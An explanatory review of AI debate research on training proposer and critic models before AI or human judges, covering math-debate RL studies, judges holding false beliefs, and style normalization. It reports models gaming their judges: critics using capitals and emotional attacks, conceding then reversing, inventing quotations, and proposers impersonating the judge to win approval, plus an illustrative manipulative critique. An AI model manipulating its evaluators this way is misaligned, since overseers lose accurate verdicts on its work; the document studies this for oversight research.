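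Selection can only pick from speeches the model already produces. If a misleading tactic appears in one of every 10,000 speeches, picking the best of 16 can make it at most 16 times more common, so it would still appear in fewer than one speech in 600, and an experimenter would probably never see it. A training run that produces a million speeches would include about 100 with the tactic even if it never became more common. If the tactic wins nearly every time, RL will reinforce it. If its frequency doubled every 100 steps, it would appear in about a tenth of speeches after 1,000 steps. These numbers are invented, but in the experiment by Liu, Yu and colleagues, the scores of the model that cited a made-up policy also rose steeply only after hundreds of training steps.

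Training can also build up a tactic piece by piece, because each rewarded change makes similar changes more likely, whereas selection starts again from the same model every time. Selection also treats each question separately, so a phrase that helps slightly on every question gets no special advantage. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that RL may favour such universal ways to hack the judge and that its method can't detect them.

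The same limit can hide improvements in honest debaters. A critic that never finds the counterexample in ten attempts might learn to find it through training. Training a critic might therefore help even when selection fails, so it may be too strict to call success under selection a necessary condition.

Michael and colleagues warned in 2023 that if researchers start from a model trained to be helpful and honest, it may almost never produce the most effective lies, so a judge can appear reliable because she hasn't seen any. Strong dishonest strategies might then emerge only in much more capable systems, before honest debaters had learned how to answer them. To prevent this, they wanted models to explore widely enough during training to discover effective lies early and learn to refute them.

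## What do debaters learn under reinforcement learning?

In 2026, two teams each used reinforcement learning to train a proposer and a critic on competition mathematics, with a judge that could read the whole problem. Wells and colleagues found that the critic learned to hack the judge, but Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, found that adding a critic reduced judge hacking. In both studies, the proposer became more accurate than one trained on the same judge's verdicts without a critic.

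### A better proposer and a less reliable judge

Wells and colleagues trained one model, Qwen3-30B, to play both proposer and critic on the harder problems in MATH, a public set of competition questions with known answers. A much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, was the judge. In the short version of the debate, the critic responds once to the proposer's solution. In the long version, the proposer then replies and the critic responds again, so the critic speaks last in both. For comparison, they also trained the proposer alone, once on the judge's verdicts and once on the correct answers (RLVR). They call training on the judge's verdicts consultancy, but it is a form of RLAIF because nobody assigns the proposer an answer.

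The proposer became more accurate in every run. With the Llama judge, both versions of debate reached higher final accuracy than consultancy but lower than RLVR. When Qwen3-30B itself was the judge, the four methods gave similar results. That judge could already tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start of training, so a critic had little to add.

However, the verdicts got worse. In the long debate before the Llama judge, the share of correct verdicts fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, mostly because the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. The Qwen judge changed in the same way, but more slowly and to a lesser extent.

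Transcripts showed that the critic had learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotional language. It complained that the work was incomplete or fell short of a full proof, which is easy to say of almost any solution. In the long debate, it also learned to say in its opening speech that the solution appeared correct, then declare it wrong in its final speech, which the proposer could not answer. Wells and colleagues attribute both habits to the rules, under which the critic gains only from rejections, faces no penalty for dishonesty and speaks last.

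The proposer kept improving even as the judge rejected more of its correct work. This is possible because, as in the earlier example of the more persuasive critic, training still favours the truth as long as the judge accepts correct solutions more often than wrong ones. The training algorithm runs eight debates on each question and scores each attempt against the group's average, so a correct solution can score above average even when all the rewards are low.

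This can't continue indefinitely. Suppose four of the eight attempts are correct, and the judge accepts only 5% of correct solutions and no wrong ones. The judge would reject all eight attempts in 0.95⁴, or 81%, of such groups. The proposer would learn nothing from those groups, because every attempt would have the same reward.

Wells and colleagues give several reasons for caution about their results. The published curves show only one run of each method, with a single random seed, although their other experiments gave similar results. They hoped for a positive result and spent more effort refining the instructions for debate than for consultancy. The debaters' instructions also included a note about seeking the truth, and they did not test how much this contributed. They also did not compare the trained critic with one that stayed fixed, so the improvement over consultancy may come from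 having any critic at all.

### What a proposer learns alone

Kenton and colleagues used harder problems, similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class that could still improve on such problems. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed the same throughout and solved 66.7% of the held-out problems on its own. The model in training started slightly below that score and soon passed it.

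Without a critic, the proposer's reward kept rising, but its accuracy on held-out problems peaked early and then fell. The judge's MCC fell steadily. MCC can also fall when the proposer becomes more accurate, but here reward kept rising after accuracy began to fall, so the judge had become more lenient.

The proposer learned to use an authoritative tone, take unjustified shortcuts and declare problems flawed. It also began to write parts of its solution as if it were the judge, or a critic, approving the work. This impersonation appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training and in nearly all by 60%. The judge had instructions to ignore persuasive language, but its written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

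In one published example, a secretary types letters from the top of a pile. The boss adds letters 1 to 9 to the pile in order during the day, and by lunch the secretary has typed letter 8. The question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The proposer assumed that letter 9 always arrives after lunch and is typed next. That left only the choice of which earlier letters remain, so it answered 2⁷ = 128. But the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or the boss may deliver it later in the afternoon. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 can be typed at any of *k* + 1 points in the order, or may already be done, so there are *k* + 2 possible orders. Adding these up over all possible sets of remaining letters gives 704.

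After its argument, the proposer wrote several passages as the critic and the judge, agreeing that the logic was sound, although this run had no critic. It ended with repeated remarks about being rewarded. The judge accepted the answer but restated the argument with letter 9 typed last, when the proposer had put it first, so the judge seems not to have followed the solution it endorsed.

Impersonation can help on every problem, so it is an example of the universal trick that Arcadia Alignment feared its selection method would miss. Other results from the same study suggest that such tricks transfer easily. Under RLVR, the reward was much higher on training problems than on held-out ones. With an AI judge, the gap was much smaller, and it remained smaller when the researchers cut the training set to a fifth of its size. They infer that convincing a judge generalises more easily than solving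 mathematics. This may be because a judge's weaknesses are similar across questions, whereas mathematical skills are more specific.

### What changes with a critic

When Kenton and colleagues added a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and the proposer's accuracy levelled off near its peak instead of falling. Late in training, the proposer still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed, but it didn't use the other tricks seen when the proposer was trained alone. The judge went back to working through solutions step by step.

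The critic learned a mixture of useful and useless attacks. It pointed out steps that the proposer had skipped or failed to justify, which the judge found convincing. It also quibbled about the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. Quibbles sometimes won a few of the judge's eight votes but rarely a majority. In a post about the study, Kenton and colleagues add that the critic used bold type and capital letters and demanded a verdict against "a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". They regard these tactics as judge hacking.

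Two published debates show the critic making a valid objection and an invalid one. In the first, the proposer had to find the smallest value of an expression in three positive numbers. It found a lower limit for an intermediate quantity and assumed that some choice of numbers reached it. The critic, allowed 100 words, replied that no choice did, and the judge checked this and rejected the solution. In the second, the proposer had correctly solved a problem about logarithms, and the critic accused it of contradicting itself. The judge went through each case and accepted the solution. The researchers picked these transcripts as illustrations, so they are weak evidence of how often each outcome occurred.

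Telling the critic to be honest made no lasting difference. One set of instructions called it an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions, while another told it to give the strongest possible evidence against the proposer. Early in training the critic often conceded, but the reward overrode the instructions, and by the end it rarely conceded and used the same tactics under both sets.

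These results depend on keeping critiques short. Every debate in the main comparison limited each critique to 50, 100 or 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, critiques grew much longer, the critic won on almost every problem and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless the rules restrain the players.

### How much of the gap did the critic close?

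The researchers compared each method at its peak accuracy on held-out problems.

| Training reward | Peak accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdict, no critic (RLAIF) | 72.63% | 71.74% |
| Judge's verdict, with a critic | 74.74% | 73.69% |
| Correct answers (RLVR) | 77.30% | 75.85% |

The difference between the first and last rows is the accuracy that a proposer loses, at its best, by learning from this judge alone. The share that debate recovers is

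(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%.

The critic adds about 21 correct answers per 1,000. The percentage is also much less certain than it looks, because it is one small difference divided by another. It falls to 23% if debate's accuracy is set to the lower end of its interval, and rises to 66% if RLVR's is instead.

The table pools three runs without a critic, four debate runs with one, and one RLVR run. The debate runs used different word limits or instructions, but the researchers report that they behaved similarly. They calculate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this estimate is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

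Training past the peak reduces accuracy much less with a critic than without one, which the researchers consider a more useful result than the comparison of peaks. They could find each peak only because they knew the answers. A developer working on questions without known answers couldn't tell when to stop, and without a critic would probably train too long and end up with a less accurate model.

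### Had the debaters stopped changing?

Two debaters can have a stable win rate while both are still learning, if they improve at the same pace. To test for this, Kenton and colleagues saved copies of the model during one of the debate runs and matched each proposer against critics from slightly earlier and slightly later, 5% of the run apart. A proposer should do worse against the later critic if the critic is still learning, and a later proposer should do better against the same critic if the proposer is still learning.

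The critic improved for roughly the first quarter of the run. The proposer improved for about the first 40%, and accuracy levelled off at around the same point. After that, neither debater improved consistently. The researchers saw no clear sign of cycling, in which each new tactic beats the last one but loses to an older one. However, they compared copies of the debaters only 5% of a run apart, which could miss a slow drift.

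The judge held up while both debaters were learning and after they had apparently stopped, which helps show whether an opponent prevents judge hacking or just delays it. But the debate runs also used a quarter of the learning rate, the setting that controls how far each step changes the model, and only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. By learning rate alone, a full debate run corresponds to about the first quarter of a run without a critic, and impersonation did not reach 90% in those runs until the 30% mark. Slower training could therefore explain some of the apparent protection. The plateau is evidence against slower training being the whole explanation, because accuracy without a critic began to fall soon after its peak. A run without a critic at the lower learning rate would be a fairer comparison.

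When the researchers weakened the judge, Flash Lite, by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, its MCC was much less stable even with a critic, though still better than without one. In the two-turn debate, at least, the critic seems to have slowed the decline in this judge's verdicts without stopping it. The critic turned to making up quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it. Giving the proposer a chance to reply improved the verdicts.

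### Would any second answer or critic do?

In the experiments by Arnesen and colleagues, most of debate's advantage came from the judge hearing a case for each answer. That suggests a simpler method, where the judge compares two independent solutions. Kenton and colleagues tried this by showing the judge two attempts by the same model at the same problem. They gave the attempt the judge preferred a reward of 1 and the other 0. They hoped that a correct solution would make the mistakes in a wrong one easier to notice.

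When the judge compared two solutions, the proposer hacked it faster than when the judge saw one at a time. The judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness, and the comparison trained the proposer more efficiently to satisfy them. The two attempts could give the same answer, right or wrong, whereas the two consultants in Arnesen's experiments had to defend opposite answers. Neither attempt pointed out mistakes in the other. The test was preliminary, but it suggests that competition between persuasive answers is not enough to keep a judge accurate.

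In other preliminary debates, the researchers used a fixed model as the critic or allowed draws, and the results were similar to or worse than those from training without a critic. They concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the proposer. In Arcadia Alignment's best-of-N experiments, however, selecting harsher critiques added almost nothing. The results may differ because a proposer under long training has time to learn how to get past a critic that never changes, but no one has compared fixed and trained critics in a full experiment.

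### A debate game that the models barely learned

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models on the prover-estimator game, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed to deal with obfuscated arguments. They used the QuALITY reading questions and small Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. A game begins with the claim that a particular answer is correct. The prover breaks the claim into smaller ones, and the estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks the claim it thinks the estimator has misjudged most, and the process repeats. When the claims are simple enough, a stronger model checks the last one against the story.

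The estimator learned by minimising its Brier score, the squared difference between its stated probability and the truth (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one). A probability of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the claim is true and 0.64 if it is false. The prover earned reward for exposing the estimator's errors and for reaching correct answers.

Neither side learned much. The Brier scores fluctuated without steady improvement, and the 1-billion-parameter estimator was right only about 60% of the time. The provers' average reward stayed negative or close to zero. The prover also ended training behaving almost the same as the model it started from, by a standard measure. In a sample game with the 3-billion-parameter model, the smaller claims had little to do with the original claim, and the estimator put every probability near 0.5.

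Guan and Hou write in their abstract that the agents either exploited the estimator or fell into uninformative play. Their measurements support the second description better, since a prover that has hardly changed cannot have learned much about exploiting the estimator. They also argue that the problem is structural and not just a matter of scale, because incentives that are good in theory do not guarantee that a model can learn the intended behaviour. They may be right, but they updated the prover only once every five rounds and trained the smallest models for at most 100 rounds, so those provers had at most about 20 updates. They list small models, shallow debates and unreliable checking among the limitations, and they didn't test the game on obfuscated arguments. The experiment shows that a debate game can be too hard for its players to learn, which is a different outcome from either truth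 or persuasion winning.

### Why did the two mathematics studies disagree?

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* cites both mathematics studies and calls debate training promising, with judge exploitation still an open challenge. In both studies, training through debate produced a better proposer than training on the judge's verdicts alone, but the critic stopped conceding and attacked correct solutions. The judge gave in more often in one study than in the other, and the experiments differ in several ways that might explain this.

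| | Wells and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Harder part of MATH, which the model already did well on | Similar to the invitational contest, with room to improve |
| Private reasoning | At most 768 tokens at a time | No reported cap |
| Main judge | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, eight votes |
| Critique | At most 768 tokens | At most 50 to 150 words |
| Training | About 100 steps | Not given in steps |

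Critique length is the best-supported explanation. When Kenton and colleagues removed the word limit, the critic came to dominate, similar to what Wells and colleagues reported. However, accuracy collapsed in the Gemini runs without a limit but kept rising in the Qwen runs. When a critic wins nearly every debate, right and wrong solutions earn almost the same reward, and perhaps the Qwen critic was not yet winning that often when training ended.

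Both teams also have evidence that judge strength matters. Wells and colleagues found that rejections of correct solutions rose more slowly with the stronger Qwen judge, and Kenton and colleagues found that their judge was easier to fool once it could no longer reason. Each comparison was made within one experiment, so neither shows how much of the difference between the studies comes from the judges. Flash Lite's instructions may also have helped it, because they warned that the critic was looking for flaws even in correct solutions. Wells and colleagues say they did little to refine their Llama judge.

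The explanation based on task difficulty is a conjecture by Kenton and colleagues. They point out that the Qwen model already solved and judged most of the MATH problems well, and they think this led Wells and colleagues to restrict its reasoning artificially. A critic facing mostly correct solutions has few real mistakes to find, so it may get more reward by learning to bluff than by learning mathematics. Short private reasoning could have the same effect by making real mistakes harder to find. Both ideas are plausible, but neither team trained debaters under conditions that differed only in problem difficulty or only in reasoning length.

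The amount of training is also an untested explanation. The Qwen critic began to fool its judge within about 50 steps, so hacking did not require an especially long run. More training might have taught the Qwen proposer to answer spurious critiques, or let the critic win so often that the proposer stopped improving.

The critic also spoke last in the main Gemini debates, so speaking last cannot explain the disagreement by itself. But the Qwen critic's trick of agreeing first needs two turns, and the Gemini critic had only one.

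## Does the honest debater lose when the truth sounds implausible?

The judges in the mathematics experiments had little reason to favour a particular answer before reading the solution. On other questions, a judge may feel sure of the wrong answer before the debate starts. The honest debater then has a harder task than the dishonest one, because the honest debater can only win if the judge changes her mind.

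The Monty Hall problem is a well-known example of a truth that sounds implausible. A game show has three closed doors, with a car behind one and goats behind the other two. The contestant picks a door. The host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the other doors to reveal a goat, then offers the contestant a chance to switch. Switching wins two-thirds of the time, but most people feel sure that the two remaining doors are equally likely to hide the car.

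Suppose Alice and Bob are debating the Monty Hall problem. Alice argues that switching doors wins the car two-thirds of the time, and Bob argues that it wins half the time. Bob only needs to point out that two closed doors and one car remain. Alice has to explain that the first pick is wrong two-thirds of the time, and that whenever it is wrong, the host must open the only other door with a goat, which leaves the car behind the door he offers. Bob can reply that opening a door removes one possibility and leaves the other two equally likely. He would be right if the host had opened a door at random and happened to find a goat, so the judge has to notice that the host deliberately avoided the car to see why Bob is wrong.

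### How a careful judge can reward the wrong answer

The honest debater can lose even when the judge updates correctly on the evidence. Suppose the judge gives the true answer a 10% chance before the debate, so the odds are 1 to 9. The debate then provides evidence that she would be four times as likely to see if that answer were right as if it were wrong. By Bayes' rule, she multiplies the odds by four, which gives 4 to 9, or a probability of 4/13 ≈ 31%. She still thinks the false answer is more likely, so she rewards the debater who argued for it. To win, the honest debater would need evidence that favours the true answer by more than nine to one.

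Over many questions, verdicts like this can teach a model to give the expected answer. Suppose there are 100 questions, each with an expected answer and a surprising one, and the judge is right to give the surprising answer a 10% chance, so it is true on ten of them. The evidence always favours the truth four to one. The judge's confidence in the expected answer rises from 90% to 97% when it is true, but her confidence in the surprising answer rises only from 10% to 31% when that is true, so she chooses the expected answer every time. A model that is always right therefore wins 90 debates, and a model that always gives the expected answer wins 100. Training would push the first model to behave like the second, and its accuracy would fall from 100% to 90% because it would now be wrong on the ten questions where it knew something the judge did not.

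Models can behave this way even without such training. In Carro and colleagues' experiment on moral dilemmas, models often gave up their own view for one they expected the judge to hold.

Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits one's existing beliefs, increases the disadvantage. If the judge treats the four-to-one evidence as only two to one because she dislikes the conclusion it supports, she ends with a probability of 2/11, or 18%.

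### People who start with a false belief

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, a 2026 study by Carro, Mester and a larger team, measured what people believed before they read a debate. It involved 507 people across five conditions, including some with group discussion, and covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. In the main single-judge condition, each person took part in one debate:

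1. The participant chooses between two general statements, such as whether or not anyone has built an aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound.
2. The participant chooses between two specific statements on the same topic and rates their confidence from 0 to 100.
3. The participant reads a three-round debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defend one of the specific statements.
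4. The participant chooses between the specific statements again and gives a new confidence rating.

One true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false alternative was that the country funded research into such flights and abandoned the effort because the flights were not viable. The debater defending the falsehood argued, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." This argument sounds reasonable to a judge who already doubts that supersonic aircraft exist.

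The table shows how often participants chose the true specific statement before and after the debate or consultancy.

| General belief at the start | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| True | 61.7% → 70.2% | 60.4% → 58.3% |
| False | 20.0% → 44.4% | 37.5% → 34.4% |
| Everyone | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

The overall improvement from debate was statistically significant (*p* = 0.028). Of the 92 people who read a debate, 19 switched to the right answer and four to the wrong one. Of the 80 in consultancy, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. Consultancy still raised average confidence from 57 to 73, more than debate did. The debate group had more room to improve because it started with lower accuracy. The final gap of about 9 points is therefore a more cautious measure of debate's advantage than the difference between the two groups' changes in accuracy.

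Debate more than doubled the accuracy of people who began with a false general belief, but they were still right less than half the time. A debater trained on their verdicts would get more reward for defending the false claim. This group had only 45 people, and its improvement was not statistically significant on its own after correction for multiple comparisons.

People in the debate group also weren't very sure of their first answers, with confidence averaging 58 out of 100. The researchers chose unfamiliar topics, partly because familiarity affects confirmation bias. Someone who feels certain about the Monty Hall problem may be much harder to persuade.

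They also tested whether a correction carried over to related questions. Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different one on the same topic. After reading about American policy in the 1970s, for example, a participant might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 50.6% on the original question before the debate and 58.4% on the new question afterwards. The second figure has a 95% confidence interval of 49% to 67%, so it may be no better than chance. The researchers point out that people did about as well on related questions as on the questions they had read about. However, the true difference could be more than 13 points in either direction, so it is unclear how much the corrections carried over.

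### AI judges with false beliefs

The AI judges could often pick the true statement before reading a debate, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so 85% of the time. To create judges that started out wrong, the researchers wrote a false general belief into the models' instructions and told them to respond from that perspective. The instructions also allowed the models to change their verdicts if the debate gave strong enough reasons. For comparison, the same models judged the debates with a true belief in their instructions.

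| Judge | Accuracy with a false belief | Accuracy with a true belief |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.1% → 8.1% | 91.4% → 93.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.7% → 5.6% | 86.4% → 99.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.1% → 7.6% | 99.0% → 100% |
| GPT-4o | 17.7% → 26.8% | 89.9% → 94.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5% → 20.2% | 97.0% → 100% |

The judge in the Bayesian example moved towards the truth, though not far enough. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 instead moved towards whichever belief the researchers had given them. When that belief was false, Claude's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1%, which could be chance (*p* = 0.13), but GPT-5.2's fall could not plausibly be (*p* < 0.001). In seven further runs, some with a mix of models, judges with false beliefs also became less accurate after reading the debate alone, though sometimes only very slightly. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, became more accurate.

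This may be because, in a debate, one side always argues for what the judge already believes. In consultancy, where the judge, Claude Sonnet 4, was given only one side's arguments, its accuracy rose from 11% to 21% when its prior belief was false and fell from 92% to 75% when that belief was true.

Another possibility is that the judges were following instructions. A model told to speak from a certain perspective may stay in that role even after hearing a good argument against it, and the researchers acknowledge that this could explain part of the result. Debate might affect a false belief differently if the model picked it up in training. When the judges were not assigned a belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall was not significant.

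The researchers tried stronger ways of inducing beliefs in three small open models. They gave the models personas with demographic details and adjusted their internal activations to resemble those of a character such as a physicist or someone afraid of flying. Debate did not significantly improve any of these judges. With all the methods combined, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy under a false belief fell from 30.7% to 4.1%. Much of the small models' overall decline came from debates that presented the true side second, so the effect of belief can't be cleanly separated from their bias towards the first argument.

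### Claims people already disagree about

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, by Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), used COVID-19, a subject on which people had stronger views. The researchers recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views and half sceptical of the scientific consensus. They drew on 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles. Mainstream views can make a true claim sound implausible too. Someone who believes masks work may be reluctant to accept that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones.

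Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it about the same (61.4% before, 60.0% after). Among people with mainstream views, final accuracy was 15.2 points higher with debate than with consultancy. Among sceptics, the gap was 4.7 points and could be due to chance (*p* = 0.2). The published conference version also covers claims about climate change and reports a 4 to 10 point advantage for debate across the two subjects.

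Before the debate, the sceptics were right almost as often as the others (62.0% against 64.2%), so a person's general outlook was little help in predicting which truths they would find implausible. Their confidence in the wrong answer is a better guide. The table covers only sessions where the judge started out wrong.

| Confidence in the wrong answer | Corrected after debate | Corrected after consultancy |
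|---|---|---|
| Low (0–40) | 61.5% | 53.6% |
| Moderate (40–70) | 50.0% | 46.5% |
| Strong (70–100) | 33.3% | 41.9% |

The more confident people were in a wrong answer, the less often debate corrected them. When they were strongly confident, the honest debater lost two times out of three. None of the differences between debate and consultancy in this table is statistically significant.

Debate did better than consultancy mainly because fewer judges who were already right changed their minds. Among judges who were strongly confident in the right answer, 13.1% switched to the wrong one after a debate, compared with 26.7% after consultancy.

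An opponent can also keep a judge from correcting a mistaken belief. When a consultant argued for the truth to a judge who had chosen the wrong answer, the judge switched 75% of the time, more often than in any row of the debate column. When a consultant argued for a falsehood to a judge who had chosen the right answer, the judge switched 51% of the time. Having an opponent makes both kinds of change less likely. This helps if the judge is usually right to begin with, but it hurts the honest debater when the judge starts out wrong.

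Rahman and colleagues also gave AI judges personas and beliefs modelled on the human participants. These judges were 78.5% accurate after debate, compared with 69.8% for AI judges without personas. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* suggests that the two studies may differ in how strongly the assigned beliefs overrode what the models already knew.

### When the judge trusts the model

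A judge can also have a prior belief about the debater. For example, in a study by Recchia and colleagues for the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, people grew more confident even in a model's wrong answers. In the main experiment, 106 freelancers each received 48 questions on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, together with GPT-4's answers. Half also received the model's suggestions about what to check, but these had no overall benefit.

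That experiment did not include debate, but a preliminary one with 192 people came closer to it. An older model alone answered 75% of the questions correctly. People who could chat with it were right 69% of the time, and those who also read a short argument for each answer were right 73% of the time. Even with these arguments, people did no better than if they had accepted the model's answers.

Recchia and colleagues suspect that deference also explains some earlier successes. They reanalysed an experiment in which people worked with a model on factual questions. Longer conversations were associated with more mistakes, and people who never consulted the model did best. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. People can't catch a more knowledgeable model's mistakes this way.

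A proposer's good record makes it harder for a critic to win. If the judge believes the proposer is right 75% of the time, the critic needs evidence that favours its side by more than three to one. If training raises the proposer's accuracy to 95% and the judge knows this, the critic needs evidence stronger than 19 to one. The proposer's remaining mistakes become harder to expose even if the critic is as good as before. Recchia and colleagues say that an ideal judge would have neutral expectations and would not know which side the model favours. Experimenters can hide which side it favours when they assign two debaters to opposite answers, but not when they tell the judge that one model has proposed an answer and another is attacking it.

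### What could help the honest debater?

Alice could make a longer argument that starts from something the judge already accepts. In the Monty Hall debate, she could ask the judge to imagine 100 doors, with the host opening 98 to reveal goats. Most people agree that the first pick out of 100 was almost certainly wrong, so the car is almost certainly behind the other closed door. Alice can then ask why the same reasoning should fail with three doors.

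In the Bayesian example, a second independent piece of 4:1 evidence would raise the odds from 4:9 to 16:9, or 64%, and the truth would win. If confirmation bias made the judge count each piece as only 2:1, Alice would need four pieces to win. If the judge gave contrary evidence no weight, no amount would be enough.

Rahman and colleagues and the 2026 study both kept debates at three rounds, so neither tested whether longer debates help in this way. The 2026 study also made it hard to argue from shared premises, because its debaters did not know what the judge believed and the rules forbade them to assume the opposing general belief, even for the sake of argument. Telling debaters what the judge believes might help the honest one find common ground, but it would also help the dishonest one choose a falsehood the judge already finds plausible.

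Alice could also break her claim into steps the judge can check. If the contestant has picked door 1, the car is equally likely to be behind door 1, 2 or 3. Switching loses in the first case and wins in the other two. A judge who accepts each case has to accept the conclusion. But if the judge gives the conclusion only a 10% chance, and the steps together guarantee it, she can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to all the steps being true. She will expect to find a mistake in one of them, and Bob will offer her one. Breaking the claim down helps only if the judge can check each step well enough to trust it more than her intuition.

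*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes the closest thing to a test of this with people, a game in which two players argue before a judge about whether a hidden picture shows a cat or a dog. The honest player tries to narrow the disagreement to smaller and smaller regions until revealing a single pixel exposes the lie. The honest player usually won in informal play, but the judges had no reason to expect one animal over the other, so the game does not show whether the method works when the truth contradicts a judge's firm belief.

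Letting an unsure judge abstain would change what training rewards. Suppose the judge in the 100-question example gives a reward only when she is at least 75% confident. She would decide the 90 questions on which she is 97% confident and abstain on the ten where she gives the falsehood 69%. The model that is always right and the model that always gives the expected answer would then each win 90 debates, so training would no longer favour the expected answer, but it would not reward the truth on the ten surprising questions either. Abstention also fails when the judge starts out very sure of the falsehood. If she initially gave the truth only a 1% chance, she would still be 96% sure of the falsehood after hearing the four-to-one evidence, and would reward it.

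None of these studies trained a model with such a rule, but *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested whether confidence could identify the verdicts worth keeping. People who had read a debate were right 61.3% of the time overall and 74.0% of the time when their confidence was at least 75. Raising the threshold to 85 increased accuracy only to 75.0% and kept 27.6% of the verdicts. These figures combine people who began with a true general belief and people who began with a false one, so they do not show whether abstention would work for the second group.

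AI judges with false beliefs were usually more confident in their wrong verdicts than in their right ones. A rule that kept only confident verdicts would have discarded many of the cases in which debate had corrected the judge.

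## Can limits on style and format take away the advantage of rhetoric?

Abstention changes which verdicts count. Developers can also change what the judge reads by restricting how debaters present their arguments. Asking the judge to disregard rhetoric is not enough. Kenton and colleagues told their judge to ignore persuasive language, but a proposer trained without a critic still hacked it. Removing capital letters from an argument before the judge reads it, however, keeps them from swaying the judge.

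An argument's content is its claims and the reasons given for them. Its style is everything that could change while the content stays the same, such as layout, emphasis, tone and repetition. The distinction isn't always clear, because a change in tone can also change the claim, as when "the proof fails" becomes "the proof may fail." A debater can also mislead through content, by inventing a fact or leaving one out, and changing the style won't fix that.

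### Rewriting arguments in a plain style

Style normalization means rewriting arguments into a uniform plain style before the judge sees them. In a debate, it could work as follows:

1. A separate model lists the claims in the argument, with the reasons and quotations offered for each.
2. It writes them out in short, plain sentences without emphasis, repetition or instructions to the judge, and copies quotations and formulas exactly.
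3. A second model checks that the new version makes every claim in the original and adds none. If it doesn't, the rewriter tries again.
4. The judge reads only the rewritten arguments, from both sides, and her verdict sets the debaters' rewards.

Here is an example, made up for illustration. A shop raises a price by 20% and then cuts the new price by 20%. The proposer correctly answers that the price ends up 4% lower, because 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. The critic, who earns reward only if the judge rejects this answer, writes:

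> **STOP!** This solution contains a CATASTROPHIC, IRREFUTABLE FLAW. The proposer writes that "the two changes cancel out", which flatly CONTRADICTS the final answer. Worse, the proposer NEVER gives a starting price, so the whole calculation is MEANINGLESS. The judge **must** reject it.

The tone is similar to that of the trained critic that Kenton and colleagues describe. The first step finds four claims in this critique:

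1. The solution contains the words "the two changes cancel out".
2. Those words contradict the final answer.
3. The solution gives no starting price.
4. The percentage change depends on the starting price.

The rewritten critique might read: "The solution states that 'the two changes cancel out', which contradicts its final answer. It gives no starting price, and the percentage change depends on the starting price." This version keeps all four claims, so it passes the check.

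The critique is now calmly worded, but it is still wrong. The proposer never wrote the quoted words. The solution lacks a starting price but doesn't need one, because any starting price ends up 4% lower. For example, 100 rises to 120 and then falls to 96. Rewriting the critique helps a judge who would have been swayed by the capitals, but not one who is unsure about percentages. It might even hurt her, because the capitals could have made her suspicious.

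### How much does rewriting change?

Rewriting should work best against biases unrelated to content. For example, most of Soumik's AI judges strongly preferred markdown to the same answer in plain prose. A perfect rewriter would turn both versions into the same text, so the judge could not favor either one.

Removing the formatting alone leaves most differences in style untouched. *Bias Control and Injection for Multi-Agent Aggregation* (2026) tested this on reasoning traces, the working that a model writes out on the way to an answer. It paired traces by different models that reached the same answer to the same problem, and measured the distance between them in the internal representations of another language model, Phi. Stripping out the formatting reduced the average distance by 1.7%, while full normalization, which also changed the wording, reduced it by 8.2%. So about four-fifths of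 the reduction came from changes to the wording.

Full normalization also made it harder to tell from the presentation which model had written a trace, which could help when a judge favours a model she recognises. But more than 90% of the original distance between the texts remained. Some of it may be legitimate, since two models can reach the same answer by different reasoning, and some may be style that the rewriter missed. Distance doesn't measure persuasiveness, so we can't tell from these figures how many verdicts rewriting would correct.

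Chatbot rankings based on people's votes can correct for style statistically, without changing the answers. Analysts estimate how much features such as length and formatting affect the votes, then subtract that effect from each model's rating. Suppose model A leads model B by 70 Elo points, which means A wins 60% of the time. If the analysis attributes 50 of those points to A's longer answers, the remaining 20-point lead means A would win only 53% of the time.

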